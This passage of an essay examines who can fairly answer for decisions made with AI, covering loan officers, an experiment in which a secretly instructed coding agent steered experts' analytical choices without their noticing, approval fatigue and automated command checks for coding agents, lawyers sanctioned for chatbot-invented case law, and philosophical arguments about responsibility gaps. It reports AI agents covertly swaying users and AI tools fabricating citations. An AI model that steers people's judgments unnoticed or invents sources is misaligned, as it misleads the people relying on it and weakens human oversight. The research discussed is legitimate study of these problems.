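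Some evidence suggests that lenders benefit when officers can act on their doubts. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a small-business lender whose officers make the final decision. The officers added more to profits when they used more "soft" information, which is hard to reduce to numbers, such as an owner's account of a bad year. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

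An example shows why both findings matter. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's applicants have low scores. Of these, 200 had a single misfortune and are now good risks, with a 5% chance of default, while the other 800 have a 17.5% chance. A repaid loan earns the bank €1,000 and a default costs it €9,000. Lending to all 1,000 would lose €500,000, so a bank that knows only the score should refuse them all. But lending to the 200 good risks alone would earn €100,000. Having an officer who costs €60 an hour spend half an hour on each of the 1,000 files would cost €30,000.

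| What the officers can do | Good risks approved | Poor risks approved | Profit after review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the refusals, with no review | 0 | 0 | €0 |
| Override, without mistakes | 200 | 0 | €70,000 |
| Override, finding 80% of good risks and wrongly approving 5% of the others | 160 | 40 | €20,000 |
| Override, finding 80% of good risks and wrongly approving 10% of the others | 160 | 80 | –€10,000 |

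In the first row, 200 people who would probably have repaid go without a loan, however well the officers explain the refusals. Overrides help these people, but the bank gains money from overrides only if officers are fairly good at telling applicants who would repay from those who would not. The table leaves out the loan's value to the applicant, and that value might justify a review that loses the bank a little money.

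A bank does not have to give every officer the power to approve exceptions. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, describes a lending process in which front-desk staff can see credit scores but cannot decide clear cases, and risk analysts handle the unclear ones. One adviser, René Stephan, recalled a couple on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage. A caseworker said their situation was understandable and told Stephan to process the application manually. For this, Stephan needed to know the customers and be able to reach a colleague who could approve an exception, but did not need to understand the scoring system.

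## Professionals who approve the work of AI agents

A loan officer who receives an unexplained refusal at least knows that the explanation is missing. Professionals who use AI agents usually get an explanation, because an agent that analyses data or writes code also describes what it did, gives reasons for its choices and recommends what to do next. They can ask questions and demand changes before signing the result. They have far more information than Cigna's doctors had, but much of it comes from the system they are supposed to check.

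Understanding an agent's work matters most where more than one answer is defensible. Tests can catch a wrong sum or a broken program, but they can't determine whether a study should measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the calculations while the expert still makes such choices.

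### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), who work with the AI company Anthropic, tested that assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each participant spent about an hour using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to estimate the benefit of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it.

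The analysis required four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between the farms | Compare how the farms changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
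| How to average the results | Count every farm equally | Give more weight to farms that produce more |

Such choices can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 90 small farms grow 20% of the crop and ten large farms grow the rest. If the programme raises yields by 10% on the small farms and lowers them by 5% on the large ones, yields rise by 8.5% on average across farms, but the total harvest falls by 2%.

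For each participant, coin flips decided which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned side, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

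On the four analytical choices, participants took the agent's option 86% of the time. Some of that agreement was coincidence, since chance alone would have produced 50%. A better measure of the agent's influence is that participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option to defy the agent, the coin flips that set the agent's preferences determined about 72% of the choices. Participants decided the other 28% for themselves and matched the agent on half of those by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 points.

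Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent leaned the other way.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a weaker effect. It shifted recommendations by 17 points, and a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time even if the lean did nothing. But the agent may have influenced the recommendation mainly through how the analysts measured the programme. The coin flips on the analytical choices correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues label this analysis exploratory, and it needs repeating with more people because four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, with only about three participants for each.

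### Reasons that came from the agent

After the task, participants correctly recalled most of their decisions, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

People who don't mention the agent when they justify a statistical method aren't necessarily deceiving themselves. They should give statistical reasons, and a good reason is still good if a colleague suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that some participants may have been persuaded and others may have just gone along.

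Still, experts can be unaware of what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, and the listed price influenced them as much as it did the students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

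Unlike the German loan officers, who invented reasons because the bank's software gave them none that made sense, these analysts had sensible reasons, but many would have given different ones if the coin had landed the other way. A clear written justification used to be decent evidence that its author had thought about the decision. It is weaker evidence when an agent has supplied the arguments, and an auditor who reads only the final report would probably not notice that one had.

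### How far the result applies

The experiment amplified the agent's preferences by secretly instructing it to take a side. Ordinary agents have leans too, though a milder lean might influence users less. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave unaltered agents data-analysis tasks about medicine, elections and geopolitics, and changed how the data was described but not the numbers. The agents most often reached a positive conclusion when the description fitted the model's existing beliefs, and least often when it contradicted them.

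The experiment also used only one task, about a fictional cooperative. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) calls the task relatively low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them. An analyst who had to answer to real farmers might have argued with the agent more.

The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect. Because the leans were random, about half of the participants heard the case for each option, and the effects largely cancelled out across the group. A commercial agent could lean the same way for every user. If five consultants separately used that agent and all recommended ending the programme, the cooperative might take their agreement as strong evidence, although the agent would have produced much of that agreement.

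### When it makes sense to defer

None of the analysts made a mistake by following the agent, since both options were defensible. Researchers who study overreliance usually count how often people accept wrong advice, which they can't do when there is no right answer. An analyst with no view on how to compare the farms can reasonably take the agent's suggestion, as they might take a colleague's.

Deferring is harder to justify when the choice determines the recommendation or involves a value judgment that somebody else should make. Whether to count every farm equally depends partly on whether the programme exists for the farmers or for the harvest. The cooperative's members should decide that, and they can't unless the analyst tells them about the choice.

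The analyst must also be able to recognise a bad option. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gave 20 professionals with varying data science experience the same agent and the same test, which a large American company uses for hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and finished less as a result. An employer that rewarded only finished work would therefore favour people who checked the agent's work less.

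Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), based on interviews with 17 scientists, says that someone who delegates an analysis needs to know which methods and files the agent used and whether the results can be reproduced. All 50 analysts could have met that standard without considering the alternatives. Turner's standard is stricter. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why each choice suits the question and how the alternatives might change the conclusion. Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out its choices and give reasons an analyst might choose differently.

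An agent could also run the analysis in all 16 ways. Researchers call this multiverse analysis, and *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) lists it among the established ways of showing how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. If all 16 versions favour expanding the programme, the analyst can safely accept the agent's suggestions. If nine favour expanding it and seven favour ending it, the outcome depends on the choices, and a person should make them deliberately. This works only if somebody has identified all the choices, because an agent that listed three of the four would leave out half the versions.

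### Approving commands by the hundred

A coding agent can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. By default, Claude Code used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, quoted 93% earlier in the year. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read some requests more carefully than others. However, they may also reject a plan because they have thought of something they prefer.

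Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and at one point in each session it replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, an automated check that approves or blocks commands without asking the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Fatigue made the testers' performance worse, but even early in a session they refused only about 17% of dangerous commands, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests.

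Anthropic was making a case for its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own code or data. Developers protecting their own would probably be more careful. Even so, the results show how little a tired or indifferent reviewer adds to an automated check. Anthropic's figures imply the following split.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
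| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of them. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person would also have approved the 110 commands that neither check stopped, so in this experiment human approval would have done more to assign blame than to prevent harm.

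Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Reviewing a few important actions may work better than reviewing everything, because the reviewer has time to check each one and a reason to expect problems. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but approves each action himself when the work affects other teams.

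If an agent in auto mode deletes a database, the user approved using the agent but not the deletion, and may still have to explain it to colleagues. Auto mode also interrupts users less often, which leaves more finished work for someone to check. Anthropic says business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

Amazon's security staff take a similar view of repeated approval. In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people are "not terribly consistent" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* attributes this to alarm fatigue and the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually accept a risky shortcut because nothing has gone wrong so far. A safety driver may start looking away from the road for the same reason.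 Brandwine prefers "accountability end to end", with permissions that limit what an agent can do, according to The Executive Brief's *Amazon Security’s Eric Brandwine says humans in the loop fail*.

### Senior engineers who sign off AI-written code

Three months earlier, by contrast, Amazon had responded to a series of failures on its shopping site by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for any change they made with AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relies on the Financial Times. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. It also says that none of the failures involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki.

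Amazon describes that incident as a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. It does not say whether the tool showed the engineer where the bad advice came from, so it is unclear whether the engineer was careless in following it.

Under the reported rule, which Amazon may not have adopted, the senior engineer would have an independent basis for judging the code, because they know the wider system and can run the code themselves. In ordinary code review they can also ask the author why a line is there. If an agent wrote the code, the junior engineer may have to ask the agent, and the senior engineer then hears the answer second-hand. The senior engineer may also be short of time. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that the extra reviews would fall on a reduced workforce, because Amazon had reportedly laid off more than 30,000 employees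 since October 2025.

A second signature adds much less protection if both reviewers rely on the same description of the change. The table uses illustrative numbers, with each reviewer missing 30% of serious faults. In the middle column, the reviewers miss faults independently. In the last column, the agent's description hides 20% of the faults from everyone who reads it, and each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the rest.

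| Number of reviewers | Faults missed if reviewers are independent | Faults missed if all rely on the agent's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% |

A second reviewer who works independently catches most of the faults the first one missed. But if the reviewers all rely on the same description of a change, even a hundred signatures would leave 20% of the faults in place, while making the change look very thoroughly reviewed. A senior engineer can avoid some of this by reading the code before the description, or by running tests that the agent did not write.

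### A named person for every decision

In September 2026, a report on an expert panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) advised companies to name a human who is accountable for every decision, and also to govern the whole system. Executives seem to want guidance on this. In an earlier survey by the two organisations, which BCG (2025) cites, 69% agreed that holding AI agents accountable requires new management approaches.

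Whether a company can follow both pieces of advice depends on what it means to be accountable for a decision. Suppose a company's agents make 200,000 decisions a day. If a person must approve each one and takes a minute to do it, the company needs about 417 full-time reviewers, who would soon tire as Anthropic's testers did. If the company instead makes 20 managers accountable for 10,000 decisions a day each, it nominally follows the first piece of advice, but no manager can know the facts of 10,000 cases.

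Such a manager can still know how the system is performing. Suppose they check 100 randomly chosen decisions a day. If the error rate rises from 0.1% to 2%, the chance that a day's sample contains at least one error rises from about 10% to 87%, so they would probably notice within a few days. At the higher rate, the system would make about 200 errors a day, and the manager would see about two. It is fair to hold this manager responsible for noticing the problem and stopping the agent, provided they have the authority to stop it. Holding them responsible for each of the roughly 198 errors they did not see, as if they had personally judged those cases, would make them a liability servant.

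McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* proposes that those who use an agent be accountable for its outputs, and that those who build, train or coordinate it be accountable for its accuracy and safeguards. In its example, a marketing manager approves AI-generated emails and makes sure they suit the company's brand. This division is sensible because the manager can tell whether an email suits the brand.

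The division is less fair to the analysts in the Anthropic experiment. Each worked with one agent and heard one side of each choice, so they could not have discovered from their own session that the agent would have argued just as well for the other side. Someone who compared many sessions, or reran the same task several times with different instructions, could have discovered this. But that person would not know whether the cooperative cared more about its farmers or its total harvest. The analyst can reasonably be held responsible for finding that out, while whoever configured the agent should be held responsible for its biases.

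## Lawyers and authors who sign text written by AI

Unlike the analysts in Anthropic's experiment, a lawyer who gets a case citation from a chatbot can find out in a few minutes whether the case exists. It is therefore usually fair to punish lawyers who cite invented cases, and the threat of punishment gives them a reason to check. Researchers who sign papers written by AI have a harder task, because a long proof can take an expert weeks to verify.

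### What a lawyer promises by signing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. Lawyers may leave the research and writing to someone else, but whoever signs must still make that inquiry. Being wrong about the law does not by itself break the rule.

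The federal judge P. Kevin Castel applied this rule to AI in *Mata v. Avianca*, in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Roberto Mata had sued Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases against this argument, and it invented them. Schwartz could not practise in Castel's court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases.

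LoDuca was negligent rather than a liability servant. He could have refused to sign, and the firm had obtained an extra month to respond. Its research subscription gave only limited access to federal cases, but Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone can look up a published decision by its citation. Schwartz searched for one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and found nothing. LoDuca understandably trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, but he knew that Schwartz had little experience of federal law.

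Avianca's lawyers reported in March 2023 that they could not find the cases Mata's lawyers had cited, and in April the court ordered LoDuca to produce them. He submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The *Varghese* excerpt begins with a claim over one man's death, then switches to another man's claim that an airline kept him off an overbooked flight. Mata's lawyers did not begin to admit the truth until late May. Judge Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had confessed earlier. He fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion.

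Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He also distinguished LoDuca from a junior lawyer in an earlier case who had signed a false complaint after relying on a client's sworn statement and the firm's own files. The junior lawyer escaped punishment because he had no reason to suspect the complaint was false.

### How often it happens

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Not all of these decisions punished lawyers. In October, when the total was 2,184, the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) counted 1,492 American cases, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Some decisions contained only a warning.

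Rule 11 also applies to people without a lawyer. They can check whether a case exists, but many could not judge whether it supports their argument, so they are closer to being liability servants than the lawyers are.

Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth by late November, a pace of about 200 for the quarter, although he may add more as he finds them. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". Nobody knows how many filings contain invented material that no court has noticed.

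The errors are also becoming harder to spot. Elrod (2026) observes in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, an opinion of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, that AI now often attributes false quotations to real cases. The brief in *Fletcher* contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. A lawyer can find a false quotation by searching the text of the cited decision, but may have to read all of it to discover that it does not support the argument.

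### Why lawyers still don't check

If a brief cites 20 cases and each takes three minutes to look up, checking them all takes an hour of the lawyer's time, which might be worth $300. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1, an older free ChatGPT model, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations in a test. If errors occur independently at that rate, about 74% of briefs with 20 citations would contain at least one hallucinated citation.

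A lawyer who checks can find and delete nearly all the invented cases. By the earlier calculation for careful reading, checking is worthwhile if filing a bad brief would cost the lawyer more than about $405 on average. Vaquill AI found that the median payment was $3,000 among American lawyers' cases with a recorded payment. If a penalised lawyer pays that amount, checking is worthwhile when courts catch and penalise at least one bad brief in seven, even without counting embarrassment and lost clients.

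Better models weaken the incentive to check citations. If only 0.5% of citations were invented, about 9.5% of briefs would contain one, and the average loss from filing such a brief would have to exceed about $3,150 to justify checking. A $3,000 fine would be too small even if courts caught every bad brief. Princeton CITP found that newer models cite more cases, and less familiar ones, which makes checking slower.

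Few lawyers who get caught seem to have made such a calculation. Schwartz said he had not imagined that ChatGPT could make up a case. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects later explanations, including illness, a spouse's death and a failed internet connection. An Indiana lawyer had three days to file a brief, gave the job to a paralegal and did not review the draft carefully.

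Overwork probably explains part of this. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. This does not prove that small firms are more careless, because small firms are common in the United States and Pfefferkorn did not count how many filings they make. But a lawyer working alone has no colleague to check a brief before a deadline.

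Lawyers who buy a specialised tool still need to check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering.

Elrod's court had earlier considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any text written by AI. It dropped the idea after commenters pointed out that existing rules already impose that duty. Certification would not stop a lawyer who knowingly ignores the existing duty, but it might warn lawyers who do not know the risk. Pfefferkorn thinks that reaching all of them may require a declaration in every case and compulsory training.

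A Texas lawyer adopted a less laborious remedy after his law clerk used AI without telling him. He now requires staff to give him a printout of every case they cite, with the relevant passage highlighted. No one can supply a printout of an invented case without forging it, and the lawyer can check a real one quickly.

Fining lawyers for filing text invented by AI does little for their clients. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a lawyer who, in a client's appeal against a murder conviction, filed police testimony that ChatGPT had invented.

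### When a junior or a freelancer takes the blame

The lawyers in 404 Media's collection most often blamed their assistants. That rarely helps, because the person who signs the text is responsible for it. A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern for invented cases was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it.

A lawyer may still have to sign a filing with little chance to check it. American courts often require lawyers from elsewhere to work with local counsel, a lawyer licensed to practise in that court. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which the local lawyer said he had received the filing at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. The local lawyer accepted responsibility anyway. The sanctions decision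 seems reasonable, although a lawyer who regularly accepts filings at the last minute should eventually start refusing them.

Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, which gives the firm a reason to provide time and research tools. But courts do not always punish the firm. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but the court did not sanction his firm, which had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 staff.

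Newspapers have no equivalent of Rule 11. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a summer supplement with a reading list of 15 books. Ten of them did not exist but were attributed to real novelists, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. A freelancer had compiled the list with AI for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. He admitted he had not checked the titles, and King Features stopped working with him. The Sun-Times said its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement.

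The freelancer was at fault, because searching for 15 titles takes about 15 minutes. But an editor at King Features or at either newspaper could have done the same search. The Sun-Times had lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts two months earlier. The paper said its newsroom had not approved the supplement, which distanced its journalists from the error but also meant that it had printed pages its own editors had not checked. Dropping the freelancer punished one person's carelessness but did not add the missing check by an editor.

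### Why a conference asks authors to explain their papers

A lawyer can check that a cited case exists without understanding the argument. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes properly signed documents that contained none of the lawyer's own analysis or judgment. Courts find this absence harder to prove than the invention of a case. Research conferences have the same problem, and one is now testing authors' understanding directly.

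The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where papers consist largely of proofs. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worry that such authors will be unable to answer basic questions about their own results. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years, and thought there might be many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665.

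If one person needed 20 hours to check each paper, each of the 99 members of the programme committee would have to spend about 336 hours checking papers, or more than eight working weeks. They can ask outside experts for help, but those experts are busy too. STOC's *Call for Papers* sets out several rules for 2027, which the organisers call experiments.

| Rule | Burden on an author who doesn't understand the paper |
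|---|---|
| Each author may appear on at most five submissions | None, up to the limit |
| Authors are human, named and responsible for the paper | Risk to their reputation if someone finds a fault |
| Submissions are public | The same risk, before a wider audience |
| An author explains the work in a 20–30 minute video | They have to learn the paper or risk exposure |

Signing a paper is just as easy for an author who doesn't understand it, so a signature gives reviewers very little evidence of understanding. The machine-learning conference AISTATS requires authors to disclose their use of AI and take full responsibility for the submission, which tests their honesty and willingness to sign. A talk is better evidence of understanding, because giving one is fairly easy for someone who knows the work and much harder for someone who doesn't.

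STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask the author to explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties it overcomes. AI may help with slides and editing, but an author has to appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. It does not publish the videos.

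Preparing a talk takes time even for authors who know their subject. In *The STOC Video*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) says she spent half a week on a polished video for an earlier paper, though the new rules do not require polish. Watching all 1,665 videos would take about 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member, which is far less time than reading the proofs would take.

The video is an imperfect test. An author could rehearse an AI-written script, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. Only one author has to appear, so the others may understand none of the paper. Nervous speakers could also do badly despite knowing the work well. A short live interview would be harder to fake but would take more organising. The video deadline came two weeks after the paper deadline, which gave authors time to study a paper they had not understood when they submitted it. If they learned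 enough to explain it properly, the rule achieved part of its purpose. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the rules improved the selection of papers.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

An author who explains a proof well may still have overlooked an error in it. Software can rule out such errors even if no one understands the proof. Proof assistants such as Lean require the definitions, theorem and proof to be in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. It applies the same check whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

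Human reviewers cannot always be certain that a proof is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales and a large team then wrote a version that proof assistants could check, and finished it in 2014.

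The author still has to check that the formal theorem matches the claim in the paper. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, not –2. A theorem that involves subtraction could therefore be correct in Lean but mean something different from what the author intended. The author also has to check the definitions and any unproved assumptions, which Lean can list.

Formal proofs can take much less work to check, because a computer checks the proof and a person needs to read only the theorem and its definitions. These might take up a few hundred lines of a 100,000-line proof. Understanding those lines is enough to keep an author from being a liability servant, even if they haven't followed the proof. An author who can't read them is a liability servant, because they can't tell whether the computer has checked the right theorem.

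The author can fairly answer for whether the formal theorem matches the paper's claims, for crediting earlier work and for disclosing how they used AI. They should not have to answer for each of the 100,000 lines. If a fault in the kernel let a false step through, its developers would be better able to explain it than the author.

In autumn 2026 researchers were studying OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Somebody still had to work out why the proof succeeds before others could use its ideas. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin studied it with the help of an OpenAI model and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. Aaronson thinks she now probably understands it as well as anyone. She was not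 responsible for the proof, but she gave two talks explaining it and agreed to give them again in Austin.

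## The proposal that a commander accept the blame in advance

A lawyer who signs a brief can look up the cases it cites, but some philosophers argue that a person can fairly take the blame even for a machine that nobody can check or control, if they freely agreed to beforehand. If they are right, some people who look like liability servants have no grounds for complaint.

### The responsibility gap

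In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft flown by AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that in this case prosecutors could not fairly charge anyone, and that armies should therefore not use such weapons.

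1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can answer for the deaths. An army that ignores this treats its enemies like vermin, and leaves grieving relatives with nobody to tell them why.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent, because a weapon that learns and chooses its own targets can do things they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commanding officer did not control the weapon's choice either. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, but a shell does not choose its target.
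4. The machine cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and nobody can punish a machine that does not suffer.

Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that somebody ought to answer for although nobody fairly can.

The premise about the commander is the easiest to doubt. Himmelreich argues that commanders have enough control to be responsible. They may not choose the target, but they decide whether to release the weapon. A commander who sends a poorly tested weapon over a crowded city is at fault for that decision. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further, arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap. If there is a gap, it is probably narrow. It appears only when everyone took proper care and the weapon still caused an atrocity.

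### A blank check

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), Champagne and Tonkens accept most of Sparrow's argument but think a commander can close the gap by volunteering to accept the blame in advance. They take the term "responsibility gap" from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias.

1. Somebody must answer for what happens in war, and it has to be somebody who can suffer punishment.
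2. People can create responsibility by agreement, even where they did not cause the harm. A ship's captain, for example, takes the blame for what the ship's officers do.
3. Such an agreement is fair if the person is informed and nobody forces them.
4. A president or general can meet these conditions. They know that the weapon may act unpredictably, they can refuse to deploy it, and they enjoy the prestige of high office in return.
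5. It is therefore fair to blame and punish a leader who agreed in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does.

They call this "blank check" responsibility. They do not endorse autonomous weapons, and say the army should not use them if no leader will accept this responsibility.

*A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) extends the proposal to all autonomous robots and compares it with other ways of finding a human to blame.

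| | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The person volunteers | Blank check | Martyrdom |
| Other people choose the person | Framing | Scapegoating |

They think only the blank check is just. An employee whose company makes them sign for an AI system's decisions is hard to place in this table. The company would say that the employee volunteered by taking the job, but the employee might call the arrangement a framing.

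### Making oneself answerable

Kiener (2025) defends the milder idea that people can take on a duty to answer for a harm without taking on guilt. Taking responsibility would then be a normative power, the ability to create a duty by declaring it, as people do when they promise something.

1. People harmed by an AI system want somebody to owe them an explanation and an apology, not merely to offer them as a kindness.
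2. If the AI has left nobody responsible, nobody owes them these things.
3. Promises create duties because people benefit from being able to bind themselves to one another.
4. Taking responsibility would bring a similar benefit, and a duty to explain and apologise is light enough for a blameless person to accept.
5. People who helped to build or use the system can therefore make themselves answerable, even after the harm.

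Champagne and Tonkens object to the last step. They compare a late volunteer to a Hollywood celebrity who asks to go to jail for the genocide in Darfur, and add that someone who steps forward afterwards has done nothing to prevent the harm. The comparison is a good reason not to punish late volunteers, but listening to them is still useful, for example when an engineer goes to a victim's family and explains what the system did. Kiener's version also excludes celebrities, because they had no part in building or using the system.

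The comparison with promising is weak for a different reason: people can usually do what they promise, but someone who takes responsibility for an AI system's decision may be unable to explain it. The German loan officers, who had a duty to explain refusals, made up reasons.

### What the commander knows

Champagne and Tonkens accept that a commander who signs in advance cannot know what the weapon will do. But they argue that anyone who switches on an autonomous weapon knows it might kill civilians, and that taking a known risk can be reckless even if nobody could have predicted the particular deaths.

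That is a good reason to blame a commander for taking a bad risk, but the blank check also covers good risks. Suppose human crews would attack an unlawful target in three of every 1,000 strikes, and an autonomous weapon in one. Over 2,000 strikes, a commander who uses the weapon can expect two unlawful attacks instead of six. But the chance of at least one is about 86%, so this commander will probably be punished for making the safer choice. A commander who uses human crews has not accepted the blame in advance and may not be punished at all.

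*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, says that refusing to use AI can itself be wrong if the AI could reasonably have reduced harm to civilians. Champagne and Tonkens respond to the worry about excessive caution by suggesting that less autonomous machines might offer most or all of the same benefits. That may be true of some weapons, but somebody would have to show it for each one.

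Consent helps even less when a person approves individual decisions. Perrault describes a doctor in *The relationship between advanced AI systems and humans in 2075* who finds an AI's diagnosis strange but certifies it anyway, because the AI is known to do better alone than with a doctor's help. Perrault calls such a supervisor a "responsibility sponge". The doctor might sign willingly and still have no idea whether this patient's diagnosis is right.

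People can still sensibly promise some things without understanding the system, such as opening the records to investigators or compensating the victims. A commander, unlike a loan officer, is in a position to promise both.

### Whether the commander can refuse

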